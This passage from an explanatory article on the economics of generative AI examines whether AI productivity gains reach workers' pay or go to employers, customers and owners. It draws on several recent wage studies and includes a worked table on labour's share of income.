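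This power lowers pay, but it doesn't by itself prevent a raise. If AI increases the marginal product to $55 and ε stays the same, pay also rises 10 percent, to $45. Pay lags behind output only if the employer's power grows too. If ε fell to 3.5, pay would rise only to $42.80, and the firm would keep more than half of the gain.

There is some evidence that employers' power has grown in this way. Azar and colleagues found that direct moves between jobs fell by 29 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. People in exposed occupations also became less likely to leave a low-paying employer, while those in less exposed occupations hardly changed. Fear may contribute, since workers who expect to lose their jobs are less likely to demand a raise or risk a move. Hartley and colleagues found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to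 generative AI within two years.

Firms also pay similar workers differently, and Mincer's equation has no term for the employer. In some models of wage-setting, a firm can't pay each worker for what that person produces, so it shares gains through a higher wage for everyone. AI would then widen the pay gap between firms instead of the gap between users and non-users in the same firm. In Denmark, more productive firms were somewhat more likely to encourage AI use, which could increase pay differences between firms. But total wages have not yet grown faster at the firms that encourage it.

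Customers can also end up with the gain. Suppose an analyst writes four reports a day that sell for $100 each, and AI raises the number to five. If competing firms use the same tool and the price falls to $80, the analyst still brings in $400. Unchanged pay would still match marginal product, because the value of the analyst's output has not risen. People who buy reports are better off, and they may be richer or poorer than the analysts.

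Even without a fall in prices, a large gain on one task can add little to what a firm sells. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer and colleagues found that a rise of up to 180 percent in programmers' coding activity led to 50 percent more projects but only 30 percent more software releases. They also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. A programmer who writes nearly three times as much code may therefore bring in little extra revenue, which would give an employer no reason to triple that person's pay.

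A similar loss may occur in other office jobs. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of Danish workers, 85 percent said they spent some of the time they saved on other tasks. Those tasks may be worth less to the employer than the time saved, particularly if the rest of the organisation has not changed how it works. Some workers may also accept the same pay because AI makes their job more pleasant, a benefit that doesn't appear in their wage.

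If none of this happens, and the firm sells more at the same price without raising pay, the owners keep the gain as profit.

### Pay in occupations exposed to AI

The Danish study compares people in the same occupation, so it could miss a change that affects all of them. If AI reduced every accountant's pay by 5 percent, the ratio of users' pay to non-users' pay would stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. But people notice a pay cut more easily than a raise that AI has made smaller.

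Azar and colleagues instead compare occupations within the same industries or firms. They found that by 2025 pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen 4.9 percent relative to less exposed ones, or about 1.6 percent a year, which is small enough for an individual to overlook. Wages in job advertisements had fallen 8.7 percent by mid-2026. In the latest estimates, starting pay fell 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. Pay fell for juniors over 40 as well as for those in their twenties, so the fall seems to depend on a person's position in the firm and not only their age.

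Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, also compared American occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, but found the opposite result for pay, with earnings rising in the highly exposed occupations. Part of the difference could reflect a change over time, since their paper dates from September 2025 and Azar and colleagues have data up to June 2026. The methods differ too, since Azar and colleagues compare occupations within knowledge industries and allow for differences between firms, cities and types of work that people can do from home.

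Other evidence falls between the two. Davis found no overall relationship between exposure and wage growth, and the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employers had adjusted through hiring while base pay hardly changed. The estimates by Levy Yeyati and colleagues are closer to those of Azar and colleagues because they imply that pay in exposed occupations fell relative to pay elsewhere for most workers.

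The studies agree more about jobs than about pay. Chen and colleagues found no change in unemployment, Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in total employment, and Hartley and colleagues found no significant change in job advertisements or layoffs. The main exception is young workers, whose employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI in both the United States and Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the Danish decline was no larger at firms that encourage AI use than at those that don't, which suggests another cause, such as a weaker economy or firms that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI.

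There is somewhat better evidence that pay has fallen in exposed occupations than that it has risen, especially for people starting a job. Azar and colleagues use several sources of wage data and find a fall in each. Their figures for starting pay are partly estimates, which the data provider builds from job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey, but advertised wages, which are observed directly, show a similar drop. Neither set of figures can establish that AI was the cause.

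### Wages and profits

AI can move wage dispersion and labour's share in different directions, so one can't be inferred from the other. Labour's share is the part of total income that goes to workers instead of the owners of firms, buildings and machines.

Suppose a firm with two workers has $200 an hour left after paying for materials. One worker earns $40, the other $60, and the owners get $100. AI then raises the total to $250. The table shows three ways to divide it.

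| | Lower wage | Higher wage | Owners | Wage ratio | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40 | $60 | $100 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Everyone gains in proportion | $50 | $75 | $125 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Owners keep the whole gain | $40 | $60 | $150 | 1.50 | 40% |
| Only the lower wage rises | $50 | $60 | $140 | 1.20 | 44% |

In the last row, the wage gap narrows and labour's share falls. The owners gain four times as much as the lower-paid worker, which a study of wages alone would miss. Since profits go mostly to people who are already well off, total income could become less equal even as wages converge.

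If pass-through is as low as the Danish workers' reports suggest, AI should lower labour's share at the firms where it raises output, unless competition forces those firms to cut their prices. Workers would then gain as customers, along with everyone else who buys the product. In the Groundwork Collaborative survey of American workers, 51 percent said that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly help business owners and executives, and 6 percent said that most or all of the benefits would go to workers.

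Labour's share of income was falling before generative AI, which makes any effect of AI on it harder to identify. The model of equipment and skill that Ohanian and colleagues tested predicted the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers well for decades, but it did not predict the fall in labour's share.
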